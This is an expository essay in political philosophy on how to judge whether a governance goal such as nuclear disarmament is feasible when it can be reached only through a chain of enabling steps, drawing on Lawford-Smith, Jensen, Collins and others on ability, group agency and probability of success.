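# Judging whether a governance regime is feasible when it can be reached only through a sequence of steps

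## End states, transitions and the question of feasibility

In political philosophy, feasibility concerns whether people could bring about a proposed law, policy or institution, as distinct from whether they should want it. It applies to single measures, such as a new tax, and to whole social orders, such as socialism or a world government. It is hardest to judge when nobody can set up the proposed institutions now but somebody might be able to later, if other things happen first. Such a proposal aims at an end-state regime, meaning a finished set of institutions, and depends on enabling steps, meaning actions or changes that must come first because they make later ones possible.

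Universal nuclear disarmament is an example. The nuclear powers are not about to scrap their arsenals, but it is hard to rule out that they might in twenty years. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories*, compares disarmament with the emancipation of slaves and women's suffrage. People could have asked whether either was feasible before it happened, and we know that both were because both happened. Disarmament has not happened, and Lawford-Smith thinks the most anyone can offer about its feasibility is "more or less educated guesses".

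A claim that something is not feasible is incomplete until the speaker says for whom and by when. Suppose a diplomat says that disarmament is not feasible. Disarmament breaks no law of nature, since engineers can take a warhead apart. Lawford-Smith considers the thought that a nuclear-free world is permanently out of reach because nobody can uninvent the bomb, but people can know how to build a weapon without having one. More probably the diplomat means that no government, or group of governments, is in a position to bring disarmament about, and whether that is true depends on the date in question. Lawford-Smith describes two theorists who disagree about whether a cosmopolitan world society is feasible. One means that nobody able to create it exists today, and the other means that somebody able to create it could exist one day. The two may agree on every fact, and people easily talk past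 each other in this way when they leave out who would act and by when.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Much of the philosophical argument about such proposals has taken place within the debate over "ideal" and "non-ideal" theory. The debate goes back to John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* shaped much of the discipline, and it grew out of a complaint that theorising in his manner was too far from real politics to guide anybody. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separates three contrasts that people use the two terms to draw.

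One distinction is between full and partial compliance. Rawls worked out his principles on the assumptions that everyone obeys them and that society is developed enough to carry them out. His critics ask what people owe when others do not do their part, and Valentini's examples suggest that no single rule answers this. If a rich woman gives her fair share to the poor while the other rich give nothing, she probably ought to give more, because she could help many more people at little cost to herself. A man who already campaigns for reform five hours a week may owe no extra hours, because the campaign needs more people. Someone who knows that nobody else will come to a protest may have no duty to stand there alone, achieving nothing and making enemies. A government that would gladly disarm along with everyone else faces a similar question when the others keep their weapons.

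Valentini's contrast between utopian and realistic theory concerns which facts should limit political principles. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that no facts should limit principles of justice, and that facts matter only afterwards, when people weigh justice against other values and decide what to do. Rawls allowed a few limits, such as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists want many more, including human selfishness and the existing distribution of power. Ignoring such facts and accommodating them both have drawbacks. If justice requires the wealthy to give 60% of their income to the poor, hardly anyone will comply, so the demand has little effect. Reducing it to the 1% that selfish people will accept may have some effect, but it also hides how badly they are behaving. Valentini agrees with Joseph Carens that the right amount of realism depends on what the theory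 is for.

For a proposal that people can reach only in stages, the relevant contrast is between end-state and transitional theory. An end-state theorist describes the long-term goal. A transitional theorist asks how the goal "might be achieved, or worked toward, usually in gradual steps", in Rawls's words, quoted by Valentini. Two people who agree about compliance and realism can still disagree about the transition. They might agree that every state would honour a disarmament treaty once it was in force, and agree about how fearful governments are, but differ over whether inspections or cuts should come first. Rawls held that the end state has to come first in theory, because the transitional theorist has nothing to aim at until someone has sketched the ideal. Critics of the Target View, which holds that a political ideal should serve as the long-term goal of reform, dispute this.

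Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, thinks feasibility matters in ideal theory as well as non-ideal theory. He takes the debate over ideal theory to be about what a theorist may assume, whereas the debate over feasibility is about what her conclusions may demand of people. She could start from very generous assumptions about human behaviour and still arrive at a principle that actual people can follow. Classifying disarmament as "ideal theory" therefore does not answer the diplomat's claim about what governments can do.

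### Tests for the steps

In Rawls's transitional theory, a policy meant to move a society towards the ideal should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Each step has to pass these three tests, however good the end state is.

The moral test rules out some quick routes. Valentini describes a society that could become just quickly, but only through a civil war that would kill a great many people. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher of international law, would say that this route is not "morally accessible". A pre-emptive strike on a rival's missile silos would reduce the world's stock of warheads, but it would clearly fail the same test. A small improvement can fail less obviously if it blocks a larger one later, because the lost opportunity counts against it.

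Effectiveness is distinct from permissibility and possibility, as Rawls's discussion of foreign policy illustrates. He wanted law-abiding societies to set up a common forum in which they would expose the cruelties of oppressive and expansionist governments. This is permissible, and he evidently thought it possible. But he also thought that public criticism alone was unlikely to work, and that the same societies would have to refuse those governments military and economic help.

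That leaves political possibility, which is less clear than the others. Rawls observed that present conditions affect which steps towards the ideal are available but do not determine the ideal itself. He thought that bringing every society to that ideal in the long run took political wisdom and some luck, and that philosophy had little to add. Philosophers who have since written on feasibility have tried to add something, mostly by breaking the concept into its parts.

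### Wanting a state of affairs, reaching it and keeping it

In *Why Not Socialism?*, as Lawford-Smith reports it, Cohen asked whether socialism is desirable and, separately, whether it is feasible. A state of affairs can be either without being the other, but people often confuse the two. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace has a reason not to want disarmament, and that reason would be just as good if every government could disarm tomorrow. Cohen thought nobody knew whether socialism's principles could be fully put into practice.

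He also divided feasibility itself into accessibility and stability. A state of affairs is accessible if there is a route to it from here, and stable if it would last once reached. Lawford-Smith adopts both ideas. She treats accessibility as a series of steps that some agent could take, and uses an invented case to show why a route might not be enough. A group seizes the wealth of the rich countries under threat of nuclear attack and shares it out across the world. The redistribution takes place, but the rich countries, furious at the method, retaliate, and the egalitarian world ends almost immediately.

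Rawls's objection to a world government, which he took from Kant, also concerns what would happen after it was founded. He predicted that it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their independence, but he did not argue that founding one was impossible. Nuclear disarmament raises the same worry. If every state dismantled its last warhead at the same time, the first to rebuild a few in secret might gain a great deal, and the others would know this.

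Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, argues that instability should not count against feasibility. People can balance a spinning top on its point, so balancing it is feasible, even though a nudge will knock it over. Wiens treats stability as part of desirability, because it is a property that people often want a state of affairs to have, though they usually forget to mention it. He does not deny that stability matters. *The Stability of the Just Society* (Ingham and Wiens 2022) treats it as aSeparate question, asking whether a desirable state of affairs would persist once realised or would sooner or later degenerate.

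The example of the top does show that doing something and keeping it done are separate achievements, but Lawford-Smith anticipates this point and answers most of it. She says that political recommendations include a duration, even when nobody states it. People who campaign for nuclear disarmament almost always want it to last for something like fifty years, and "no nuclear weapons for fifty years" is itself a state of affairs that governments either can or cannot bring about. Once the duration is explicit, Wiens could accept the resulting verdict on feasibility without giving up his example.

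Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify instability, but the classification has practical consequences. If instability makes a proposal infeasible, people can rule it out without comparing it to the alternatives, some of which may be even less stable. If it only makes the proposal less attractive, they still have to make that comparison. Wiens's classification also suits the stages of a transition better, because an interim arrangement needs to last only until the next step, not for fifty years. Lawford-Smith herself makes an exception for transitional outcomes when she mentions the undesirability of working for things that will not endure.

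### Why an "infeasible" verdict carries weight

People who call a proposal infeasible usually mean that there is no need to discuss it further. The word gets this force from a principle in moral philosophy, "ought implies can". If someone is unable to do a thing, it is false that she ought to do it, which is a weaker claim than that she ought not to do it. A man who cannot swim, for example, has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. Lawford-Smith distinguishes two ways philosophers have used the principle. One is to excuse people from blame for failing to do what they could not do. The other is to show that a supposed duty nobody can carry out was never a duty. Political philosophers mainly borrow the second use, arguing that if no government could ever carry out a recommendation, it is not something governments ought to do.

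The principle does not cover every use of "ought". A coach can sensibly tell an athlete who is already jumping at her physical limit that she ought to jump higher tomorrow, because he is urging her on. People also say that the world ought to be more peaceful without having in mind anyone in particular who should make it so. Lawford-Smith thinks the principle best fits requirements, where "ought" directs somebody to act. The principle also does not carry over directly from ethics to politics. Moral philosophers generally have in mind one person deciding what to do now, whereas political philosophers usually consider an outcome that many people might produce over years, and some of the agents it requires may not exist yet.

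Southwood says that when people judge a proposal infeasible, they do not consider whether to pursue it, so they never compare its costs and benefits. That is sensible if the judgement is right, but he thinks people often reach it through bad reasoning. They infer that something is infeasible because it is unlikely, though Australia could invade Tuvalu and almost certainly never will. They call a proposal infeasible because they think it wrong. Or they confuse one proposal with another, as when someone decides that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible because a carbon-neutral economy *without higher petrol prices* is infeasible. High cost is another poor reason, since every alternative may cost more. Our diplomat could be making any of these mistakes. It is worth knowing that governments are reluctant to disarm, or that disarming would be expensive, but neither fact on its own shows that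 they cannot do it.

Wrongly judging a reform feasible also does harm. Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century as a reminder of what happens when people stop asking what institutions and human motives will allow. People who make this mistake will discover it when they try the reform, sometimes with terrible consequences. But people who wrongly think a reform infeasible do not try it, so they never see the evidence that would correct them.

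Some philosophers doubt that infeasibility cancels a demand. Southwood imagines borrowing a prized first edition of Newton's *Principia* and deliberately burning it. He can no longer return it, but it would be odd if that excused him. He suggests that infeasibility cancels a demand for the purposes of deliberation but not criticism. A demand that someone cannot meet doesn't help her decide what to do, but other people may still hold her to account for not meeting it, especially if she caused the inability herself. This seems right for governments too. A state that has spent decades making disarmament harder cannot disarm this year, but its critics may still fault it for not disarming.

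Proposals that depend on enabling steps are especially easy to misjudge as infeasible, because often they cannot be carried out now. Governments may be unable to abolish nuclear weapons today, but able to do so in twenty years if they start now on inspection and on building trust between rivals. If they conclude from their present inability that abolition is infeasible, they will not start, and in twenty years they will still be unable to do it, partly because of that conclusion. In his 2009 account of ability, Mark Jensen tried to capture this difference by distinguishing what an agent can do as things stand from what it can do later if it first does something else.

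## Jensen's account of abilities that depend on a prior step

In *The Limits of Practical Possibility* (2009), Jensen calls political feasibility "practical possibility". According to Lawford-Smith's summary, Jensen thinks a proposal is practically possible if and only if it is logically consistent, doesn't break the laws of nature, fits the history of the world so far, and lies within natural human ability.

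The first three conditions are usually easy to check. A law that promises every citizen more than the average national income is logically impossible, because raising people's incomes also raises the average. A plan that relies on a perpetual-motion machine is physically impossible. The condition about history excludes anything that would require the past to have gone differently, such as a world in which nobody ever built an atomic bomb. History can also rule out developments that were once possible. Lawford-Smith borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a line of biological development becomes permanently impossible once the environment changes or a host species dies out. She thinks something similar happens in politics, because people do not forget failed experiments such as Soviet communism.

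Nuclear disarmament passes all three of these tests, as do most proposals that people seriously debate. The remaining question is whether anyone is able to carry it out, and Jensen remarks that natural human ability "garners the most attention".

### Three kinds of ability

Jensen divides ability into three kinds. An agent with a synchronic ability can do something now. An agent with a direct diachronic ability can do it now or later without first acquiring a further ability. An agent with an indirect diachronic ability can do it later, provided she first does something else that enables her to. Lawford-Smith illustrates all three with the thesis chapter she was writing. She had a synchronic ability to work on it at that moment, a direct diachronic ability to resume work after restarting her computer if it crashed, and an indirect diachronic ability to rewrite the chapter in German if she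 took some classes first.

Lawford-Smith has to restart the computer before writing the chapter in English and take the classes before writing it in German, but only the classes make the ability indirect. She already knows how to write the chapter in English, and the crash merely interrupts her, whereas she does not yet know how to write it in German. *Non-ideal accessibility* notes that moral philosophers often define "can" as ability plus opportunity. In those terms, restarting the computer restores her opportunity to write, while the classes give her the ability.

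The line between ability and opportunity is harder to draw in politics. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, imagines some Australian citizens who have not registered to vote, though registering only means filling in an online form. They presumably know how to mark a ballot paper, so perhaps they lack only the opportunity. Lawford-Smith treats voting as something they cannot do yet but could become able to do, and she thinks it would be strange to call it infeasible just because none of them could vote today. A government that wants to disarm might lack trained inspectors, money, or the legal authority to let foreigners into its bases. Whether some earlier step would supply what is missing matters more than whether we call it an ability or an opportunity.

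Whether an indirect ability is enough depends on what a theory recommends. We can reject a recommendation that somebody who knows no German speak it right now. But if the theory recommends only that she speak German, the recommendation stands, because she can enrol in a class. *The Concept of Feasibility* suggests that one could read Jensen as hinting that "feasible" has more than one meaning.

Jensen thinks work on practical possibility mostly concerns indirect abilities. Lawford-Smith guesses he finds the other two kinds too obvious to argue about, but she doubts they are obvious. People are often wrong about what others can already do. For example, a government might not know whether its own experts can already tell a real warhead from a decoy.

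### Chains of steps

One indirect ability can depend on another. Lawford-Smith has to learn German before she can rewrite her chapter, and she has to join a class before she can learn German. As she describes Jensen's idea, we can do something now to make something else possible later, and so on without end.

His definition therefore yields a rule for chains of any length. Suppose an outcome requires steps s₁ to sₙ. The chain is within an agent's ability if she can take s₁ now and taking each step would make her able to take the next one by the time it is due.

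Suppose the only German class costs more than Lawford-Smith could possibly raise. Then she is not able to rewrite the chapter, even indirectly, because there is nothing she can do to get started. This is so even though she could learn German if she took the class, and could rewrite the chapter if she learned German. People who defend distant political goals often rely on conditionals like these. For example, if the nuclear powers trusted each other, they could accept inspection, and if they accepted inspection, they could disarm. Both claims may be true, but they do not show that any government is able to bring about disarmament unless someone identifies something a government could do today to build that trust.

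A sequence can also fail partway through, when one step comes before the next without enabling it. Lawford-Smith reports an argument that Bill Gates made in 2010 about climate targets. Many people regarded a 30% cut in carbon emissions by 2020 as progress towards an 80% cut by 2050. Gates objected that countries could reach the first target through small gains in efficiency, but the second would require radically new technology, which those gains would not help to produce. The best route to 80% might be to cut emissions very little for some years while engineers worked on the technology, and then to cut them steeply. The same could be true of disarmament. A government that scraps a hundred obsolete warheads is closer to zero but may be no better able to scrap the rest. A trial inspection at one base might make later cuts possible, even though it removes no warheads.

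The agent must also be able to finish the steps in time. If the publisher wants the German chapter by Friday, a route that takes two years is no use. And an agent can have each of two abilities without being able to use both. Lawford-Smith might be able to learn German or Portuguese this year, but not both while finishing a thesis. If a plan needs both languages, checking each one separately will make the plan look feasible when it isn't. A government might be able to afford a large inspection agency or a plant for dismantling warheads, but not both. To apply the rule properly, we have to ask what the agent could do at each point, given the time, money and other resources she has already used.

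### Which abilities people have

Lawford-Smith complains that Jensen's distinctions improve our classification of abilities but leave us "no closer to knowing what kinds of abilities people actually have". Someone may understand that if governments are able to abolish nuclear weapons, the ability is an indirect one, and still have no idea whether they are able to. The difficulty is greatest for proposals that are far from present conditions, because we may be confident about the early steps and know nothing about the later ones.

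She then defends Jensen against the complaint, arguing that a theorist can say very little about people's abilities that is both general enough to belong in a theory and specific enough to be useful. He offers a framework for thinking about particular cases, and she claims no more than that for her own account. This defence seems reasonable. Regulators can't identify solvent banks from a definition of solvency alone, but they need the definition before they can look. The defence does mean that people who know about warheads, treaties or whatever else the steps involve must still do most of the assessment separately for each proposal.

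It also assumes that we know what it is to have an ability, and philosophers disagree about that. On the best-known view, the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. But when a very good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, this analysis seems to imply that he was unable to make it, which sounds wrong. John Maier, whose survey of the debate Lawford-Smith discusses, suggests separating general from specific abilities. The golfer has the general ability to make such putts, since he has the skills, but he lacked the specific ability to make that putt under those conditions.

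The conditional analysis also has difficulty with people who are unable to try. Perhaps a woman terrified of spiders would succeed in patting one if she tried, but her fear will never let her try. The analysis would then count her as able to pat it. Lawford-Smith replies that it is just as plausible that she would try and fail because of her fear, in which case the analysis gives the right result.

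Maier's distinction is helpful for analyzing sequences of steps because each step requires a specific ability. A parliament that is generally able to ratify treaties cannot ratify one while it is dissolved for an election, so a plan that needs ratification during that period will fail.

On Lawford-Smith's own account, an agent is able to do something as long as nothing makes it impossible for her. It is enough that she *could* succeed, whether or not she *would* if she tried. This deals with the golfer, who could have made the putt, but it also treats people as able to do a great many things that they could not count on doing. Silva criticises both the account of feasibility that Lawford-Smith developed with Pablo Gilabert and her later work on her own for lacking an analysis of ability. The criticism is awkward for anyone who uses the chain rule, because "able" appears at every link. A loose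 reading of "able" allows long chains in which each step is barely possible, and Jensen's three categories are not enough to judge how likely such chains are to succeed.

### The medical-school objection

Lawford-Smith raises a different objection in a footnote. She imagines a man having a heart attack in the street. She cannot save him, but she could have gone to medical school instead of studying philosophy, or taken a first-aid course the week before. If people ought to do whatever they could have put themselves in a position to do, she may be to blame for his death. Since there would be endless cases like this, everybody would be failing in countless duties all the time.

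Part of the answer is that "ought implies can" does not give anyone a duty to do everything she can. If indirect abilities count as abilities, someone who has one cannot plead inability, but she may still have other excuses. Most people who believe in a duty to rescue strangers think it has limits, and almost none would say it requires years of medical training in case they meet a man having a heart attack.

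The timing of the supposed duty also matters. When the man collapses, Lawford-Smith has no ability to treat him, not even an indirect one, because nothing she can do now would make her a doctor in time. Jensen's third condition holds the history of the world fixed, and that history includes her decision to study philosophy. She therefore has no duty at that moment to treat him, though she may well have one to call an ambulance. If she failed in any duty to acquire the skill, it was an earlier duty to train, and we have to judge that by what she knew at the time and what she would have had to give up to train.

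The number of earlier duties is also limited. She could have become a doctor, a firefighter or a structural engineer, and each would have enabled her to save somebody. But she could not have become all three by the same age, so she had no duty to become all three. At most she had a single, demanding duty to choose well among the lives open to her.

The first-aid example is harder to dismiss, because the course takes only an afternoon. The objection has some force here, but the conclusion is not obviously absurd. We do blame a swimming-pool attendant who never learned resuscitation, and we would blame a government on a flood plain that never trained rescue crews. Both had good reason to expect the emergency and could easily have prepared for it. Foreseeable needs that are easy to prepare for probably create more duties than people like to admit. Jensen's categories don't determine how far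 ahead anyone has to look or how much effort they have to make, so answering the objection requires a separate view about how much morality can demand.

If governments cannot disarm now but could become able to in stages, they have no duty to disarm this year, though they may have a duty to begin on inspection this year if they can take that step and the burden is reasonable.

### Organised groups and crowds

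Jensen assigns all three kinds of ability to groups, so far as their actions "mimic the actions of individual agents". One group that fits this description well is the furniture-removal company in Lawford-Smith's *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012). The four friends who run it drop a piano on a child in a stairwell. None of them can lift the piano alone, but the company can lift it now. If the men first had to fetch a hoist from their van, the company would have an indirect ability to lift it.

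Other groups are much less like a person. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, the grapes in a vineyard will go bad unless they are picked soon, and there are too many for one person to pick in time. If a fruit-pickers' union operates nearby and is free, it can pick them. Lawford-Smith thinks the picking would still be feasible, strictly speaking, if the nearest union had to fly in across several countries, though it might not be worth the expense. But if there is no union, only one person who is willing to pick with others and several who flatly refuse, picking the grapes in time is not feasible, even though there are enough people to do it.

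She explains the difference by how far the people have "collectivized", meaning that they have a procedure for making decisions as a group and coordinating what the members do. A group with such a procedure is an agent, unlike an uncoordinated crowd. However, her example does not separate disorganisation from unwillingness, since the people in her crowd are both disorganised and unwilling. Forty strangers might all be eager to pick grapes but have no way of deciding who does what, and lose half the crop because everyone started on the same row and nobody brought crates. A union might have excellent procedures and use them to vote to stay at home. Lawford-Smith would say that the union is still able to pick the grapes, because an agent's reluctance to do something does not show that it cannot do it.

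Organising is an enabling step for the strangers in the vineyard. Once they have agreed on a foreman and a plan, they form a new agent with options that none of them had before. Lawford-Smith adds that such a group can become able to do still more by extending its powers, admitting new members or combining with other groups. The same applies to governments. Each nuclear power is an organised agent that can decide what to do with its own warheads, but the nuclear powers together are more like the unorganised strangers unless they set up a body through which they can decide jointly.

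But a person can organise only if at least one other person is willing to join her. Suppose the removal men panic and run away, and four strangers are passing the trapped child. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people like this might be blameworthy for failing to form a group that could help. Lawford-Smith points out that they would also have to form the group together. Before the strangers can lift the piano, they have to organise, and before they can organise, they have to coordinate on organising, and so on. Lawford-Smith says this regress stops only when each of them believes that the others will do their share.

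Under the chain rule, the strangers can begin only if one of them can take a first step alone. In a stairwell, someone usually can. A woman can shout "take that corner" whatever the others have in mind. Shouting is an enabling step if the others can hear her, understand what she wants and respond in time. If they all speak another language, she can shout but cannot organise anyone. Likewise, a government can invite its rivals to a conference, or offer to open one of its own bases, without anyone else's permission. Whether this starts a chain that leads to disarmament depends on what the invitation or offer enables its rivals to do.

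### Feasible that and feasible for

Different agents may take the steps in a chain, so it helps to specify whose abilities we mean. Lawford-Smith distinguishes two claims about a man called Jonathan. It is feasible *that* Jonathan run ten kilometres if anybody can bring it about. Stephanie can, because she could threaten to spike his vegan meals with dairy products until he runs. It is feasible *for* Jonathan to run ten kilometres only if something he could do himself might bring it about. Which claim we need depends on what we are recommending. Stephanie's threat is relevant if all that matters is that he runs, but not if he is supposed to run for his own reasons.

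Something is feasible only if it is feasible for at least one agent to bring it about. For disarmament, that agent might be an alliance that does not exist yet but that certain governments could form.

Feasibility can vary sharply between agents who face the same facts. Lawford-Smith's example is emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, the country's leader, to lift the restrictions on leaving. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because he would have to lift the restrictions first, and she saw no prospect of his doing so soon. If a plan's first step were "North Korea opens its border" and its second were "Australia issues visas", somebody could take each step, but Australia could not complete the plan because it cannot take the first step.

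Lawford-Smith worries about this mistake in discussions of world poverty and carbon emissions. Every country could do something now that would give it a further option later, and if every country took its option, the world would be carbon neutral. She denies that these abilities together show carbon neutrality to be feasible, because that inference ignores the main obstacle, which is getting countries to act together. She therefore separates the agent whose options we are asking about from all the others on whom the result depends. So when a chain passes from one agent to another, each step has to enable whoever takes the next one, and a planner should not treat somebody else's step as her own.

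### What humanity can do

Humanity is not an organised agent, so on Lawford-Smith's view it has no options of its own, although campaigners often say that it can end poverty or stop global warming. Stephanie Collins disagrees, arguing in *Abilities and Obligations* that groups can have abilities without being agents, but that large groups that are not agents cannot have obligations.

Collins says a group is not an agent when its members have no commitment to forming a single coherent set of beliefs and aims. Humanity and carbon emitters are both such groups. She thinks it is natural to say that these groups have abilities. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet together, even if they have never met. The people who buy and sell milk can standardise its price, and a mob can storm the Capitol.

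Collins gives three reasons to think that a group's ability is more than shorthand for what its members can do. First, what the members produce together depends on how their actions combine, which no member controls, as when a mob arrives all at once. Second, the group's ability can survive changes in the members' abilities. If one person could no longer afford to fly but another became able to cut down trees, humanity could still make the planet uninhabitable. Third, the group's ability often explains what happened better than a long list of what each person could do.

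Collins's definition is that a group can produce an outcome if each member is able to do something that belongs to a pattern of behaviour across the group, and that pattern would *robustly* secure the outcome. Robustness excludes flukes. If fifty philosophers each threw a dart at a board, all fifty could conceivably hit the bull's-eye, but in most similar situations at least one would miss, so the group is not able to produce that outcome. The definition doesn't require anyone to be willing, so Collins thinks humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, although it won't happen. She counts this as an advantage, because it stops people from claiming to be unable when they are only unwilling.

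Felix Pinkert sets a stricter condition for a group that can act at once. There must be exactly one salient way for the members to succeed together, and each must believe that her part is necessary. Collins objects that there are many ways to ruin a planet and that most of the people doing it never think about their contribution. Her objection is good for unintended outcomes like global warming, but less convincing when people have to coordinate on purpose. Suppose the four strangers could free the child by tipping the piano towards the wall or towards the stairs, and two of them push each way. Each was able to play a part in a pattern that would have worked, so by Collins's definition the group was able to lift the piano. Yet they had no means of settling on the same pattern. New political institutions usually require deliberate coordination too. Collins concedes that an obligation may require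 an ability that people can exercise willingly, which is narrower than the ability she defines.

Her argument against obligations has two premises. Groups of this kind cannot make decisions, and only something that can make decisions can have an obligation. To support the first premise, she considers how such a group might seem to decide. Every human being might resolve to halt climate change, but that would be several billion decisions, each controlled by the person who made it. People might persuade one another on an internet forum, but each would still have the final say over what she did. Or they might make conditional commitments, as when two people each agree to go for a walk if the other will. Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. Both drivers' decisions help to cause the turn, but it would be odd to say that they had made a decision together.

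To support the second premise, Collins points out that we address orders and requests to adults, companies and states, which can decide how to respond, and not to infants or volcanoes. Obligations are supposed to guide action by prompting decisions. If God or a visiting alien broadcast "halt climate change" to the whole planet, no individual could use the instruction as it stood, because it asks for something far beyond any one person's control. Pinkert, by contrast, thinks that people who are jointly able to do something can be jointly obliged to do it. Collins allows that joint obligations are more plausible for two people, because each can see what to do about them.

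Collins holds that humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but has no obligation to, though each agent has obligations that derive from the problem. Lawford-Smith takes a similar view of the strangers in the stairwell. A group that does not exist yet cannot be obliged to lift the piano, so whatever duties the strangers have fall on them as individuals.

"Humanity can abolish nuclear weapons" may well be true in Collins's sense, since everyone involved is able to play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would abolish them. But whether the claim meets her definition depends on how we describe the outcome. A pattern that would robustly eliminate every warhead for a day might not robustly keep the world free of them for fifty years. Even if the claim is true for fifty years, our diplomat could accept it and still maintain that no government is in a position to bring abolition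 about. Humanity has no way of deciding to begin. To answer the diplomat, a campaigner has to name an agent that can decide, such as a particular government or an existing alliance, and a step it can take now that would enable it or someone else to take the next.

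## How likely a sequence of steps is to succeed

Suppose the campaigner names a government, a step it could take this year, and every later step up to scrapping the last warhead. The diplomat might agree that each step is possible and still think the plan has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. Jensen's categories of ability cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the probability of success. Several philosophers have therefore defined feasibility by the chance that an agent would succeed if she tried, which is called the conditional account of feasibility.

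### Success if the agent tries

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, conclude that feasibility is a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying", though they allow that counterexamples may force them to amend this. They use two examples to show that feasibility differs from both possibility and likelihood. Neither logic nor the laws of nature prevent somebody who knows no medicine from operating successfully on a brain, but they think it is plainly infeasible for him to do so, because he would fail if he tried. In the other example, a father could easily go to his daughter's hockey game on Saturday morning but is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed. His going is unlikely but feasible, because he would get there if he tried.

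They do not say how high a reasonable probability is, and with any cut-off, every step in a sequence can pass while the sequence as a whole does not. Suppose the cut-off is one half and a plan has five steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success once the step before it has succeeded. Every step passes, but the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the plan falls below the cut-off. A government could be right to call the plan infeasible at the start and still find each step feasible when it came to it.

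### Lawford-Smith's two formulas

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed a categorical test for ruling proposals out and a comparative test for ranking them. They applied both to principles, institutions and the reforms that lead to those institutions, and they thought philosophers had paid least attention to the reforms. The categorical test, quoted in full in Hamlin's *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017), excludes anything that conflicts with a hard constraint, a fact that makes the outcome impossible. The comparative test ranks outcomes by how probable each is if the agent tries, given the soft constraints, which make an outcome less likely without excluding it.

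Lawford-Smith then wrote the two tests as formulas. An outcome O has binary feasibility, BF, on this condition:

BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O given that somebody performs action A. Some person or organised group must be able to perform A within the relevant period. An outcome is therefore feasible in the yes-or-no sense if at least one such action gives it a nonzero chance.

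The scalar feasibility of the outcome, SF, is a number:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here max A is the available action that gives O its highest chance. For example, how feasible it is to break a window depends on how likely it is to break when someone throws a brick at it, not when someone stares at it.

Lawford-Smith thinks political philosophers should use the scalar formula much more than the binary one. A strict yes-or-no test would throw out excellent proposals that might have worked, and a lenient one would exclude hardly anything. In the vineyard example, one woman cannot realistically pick all the grapes before they rot, but anyone reluctant to assign a probability of exactly zero will give her a minute chance, and a lenient binary test then treats her the same as the fruit-pickers' union. The scalar formula gives the union a number close to one and the woman a number close to zero. Guillery's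 doctoral thesis on feasibility argues against binary definitions, including the one Gilabert and Lawford-Smith gave. Lawford-Smith keeps the binary formula to rule out outcomes that have no chance at all, which she thinks nobody should pursue.

Above zero, there is no fixed probability of success at which a sequence becomes worth attempting. A low chance may be worth taking if the outcome would be very good, and a minor improvement may be worth pursuing only if it is nearly certain. The formula also leaves out risk, which matters to the decision.

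The formula also leaves out effort. In one of her examples, Brett could try to save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera. It would take all his time and resources, but he has enough of both, so it is feasible. Putting all your money on black at a casino is very easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly less than half. People often call a reform infeasible when they mean that it would be exhausting. That may be a good reason not to attempt it, but it lowers the reform's feasibility only if the exhaustion would make the attempt fail.

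### Hard and soft constraints

Some hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and of nature, hold for everybody at all times, while others are temporary. A builder cannot spend more this year than he could get by any means, but next year he may have more. Lawford-Smith mentions a proposal to create artificial rain clouds over the Sahara so that the land could support crops again. Whether a hard constraint rules this out depends on the technology and resources available when somebody tries it.

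Hard constraints can also apply to one agent and not another. A woman with an incurable paralysis of the legs will never be able to do anything that requires moving them, though other people can. Lawford-Smith's lack of German is also a personal constraint, but a temporary one. Many enabling steps remove a temporary hard constraint. For example, a tax office that does not know who owns which field cannot send anyone a bill. Once it has a list of owners it can, and the chance of collecting the tax rises above zero.

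The main soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural. People can campaign for socialist reforms in a capitalist economy, but the existing economy and support for it make success less likely. A reform that conflicts with most people's religion is likely to meet more resistance and less compliance. Reformers can sometimes weaken such constraints gradually, for example through education, which gives later attempts a better chance.

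*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) uses health care in the United States as an example. Other countries have cheaper and fairer systems, and Silva thinks the United States has the resources to copy them. The country's political culture and the vested interests of some voters, politicians and pressure groups prevent it from doing so. He calls this a soft constraint because persuasion and political bargaining might overcome it.

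Wiens objects to classing money, technology and institutions as soft constraints, because they all have hard limits too. Silva replies that some economic constraints can be hard while others are soft, which seems right. A ministry with money for two hundred surveyors cannot pay three hundred this month, but it may persuade the treasury to fund more next year. The distinction can be hard to apply, because a planner often does not know which kind of obstacle she faces. For example, landowners with a majority in parliament may seem immovable until somebody offers them a concession they want.

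Soft constraints can also weaken without anybody planning it. Silva cites General Social Survey figures showing that support for same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% by 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but support also rose because younger, more tolerant generations replaced older ones. Silva uses the case against Wiens, who says that anything that becomes feasible later was feasible all along by a long and complicated route. Silva replies that legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s and became so only decades later.

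Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides state a deadline. Whatever campaigners did in 1988, they had almost no chance of achieving legalisation by 1990. Their chance of achieving it by 2015 was higher, because opinion had twenty-seven years to change. Silva is right about 1990, and Wiens can be right that a route to legalisation by 2015 already existed in 1988.

### Whose motivation counts

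The conditional account assumes that the agent tries, so her reluctance doesn't make an outcome less feasible for her. The reason is mostly moral. If being unlikely to do something made it infeasible, and people had no duty to do what is infeasible, a lazy father would have no duty to watch his daughter play if he were lazy enough. Lawford-Smith makes an exception only for very strong addictions, phobias and similar conditions, where the person would fail even if she tried.

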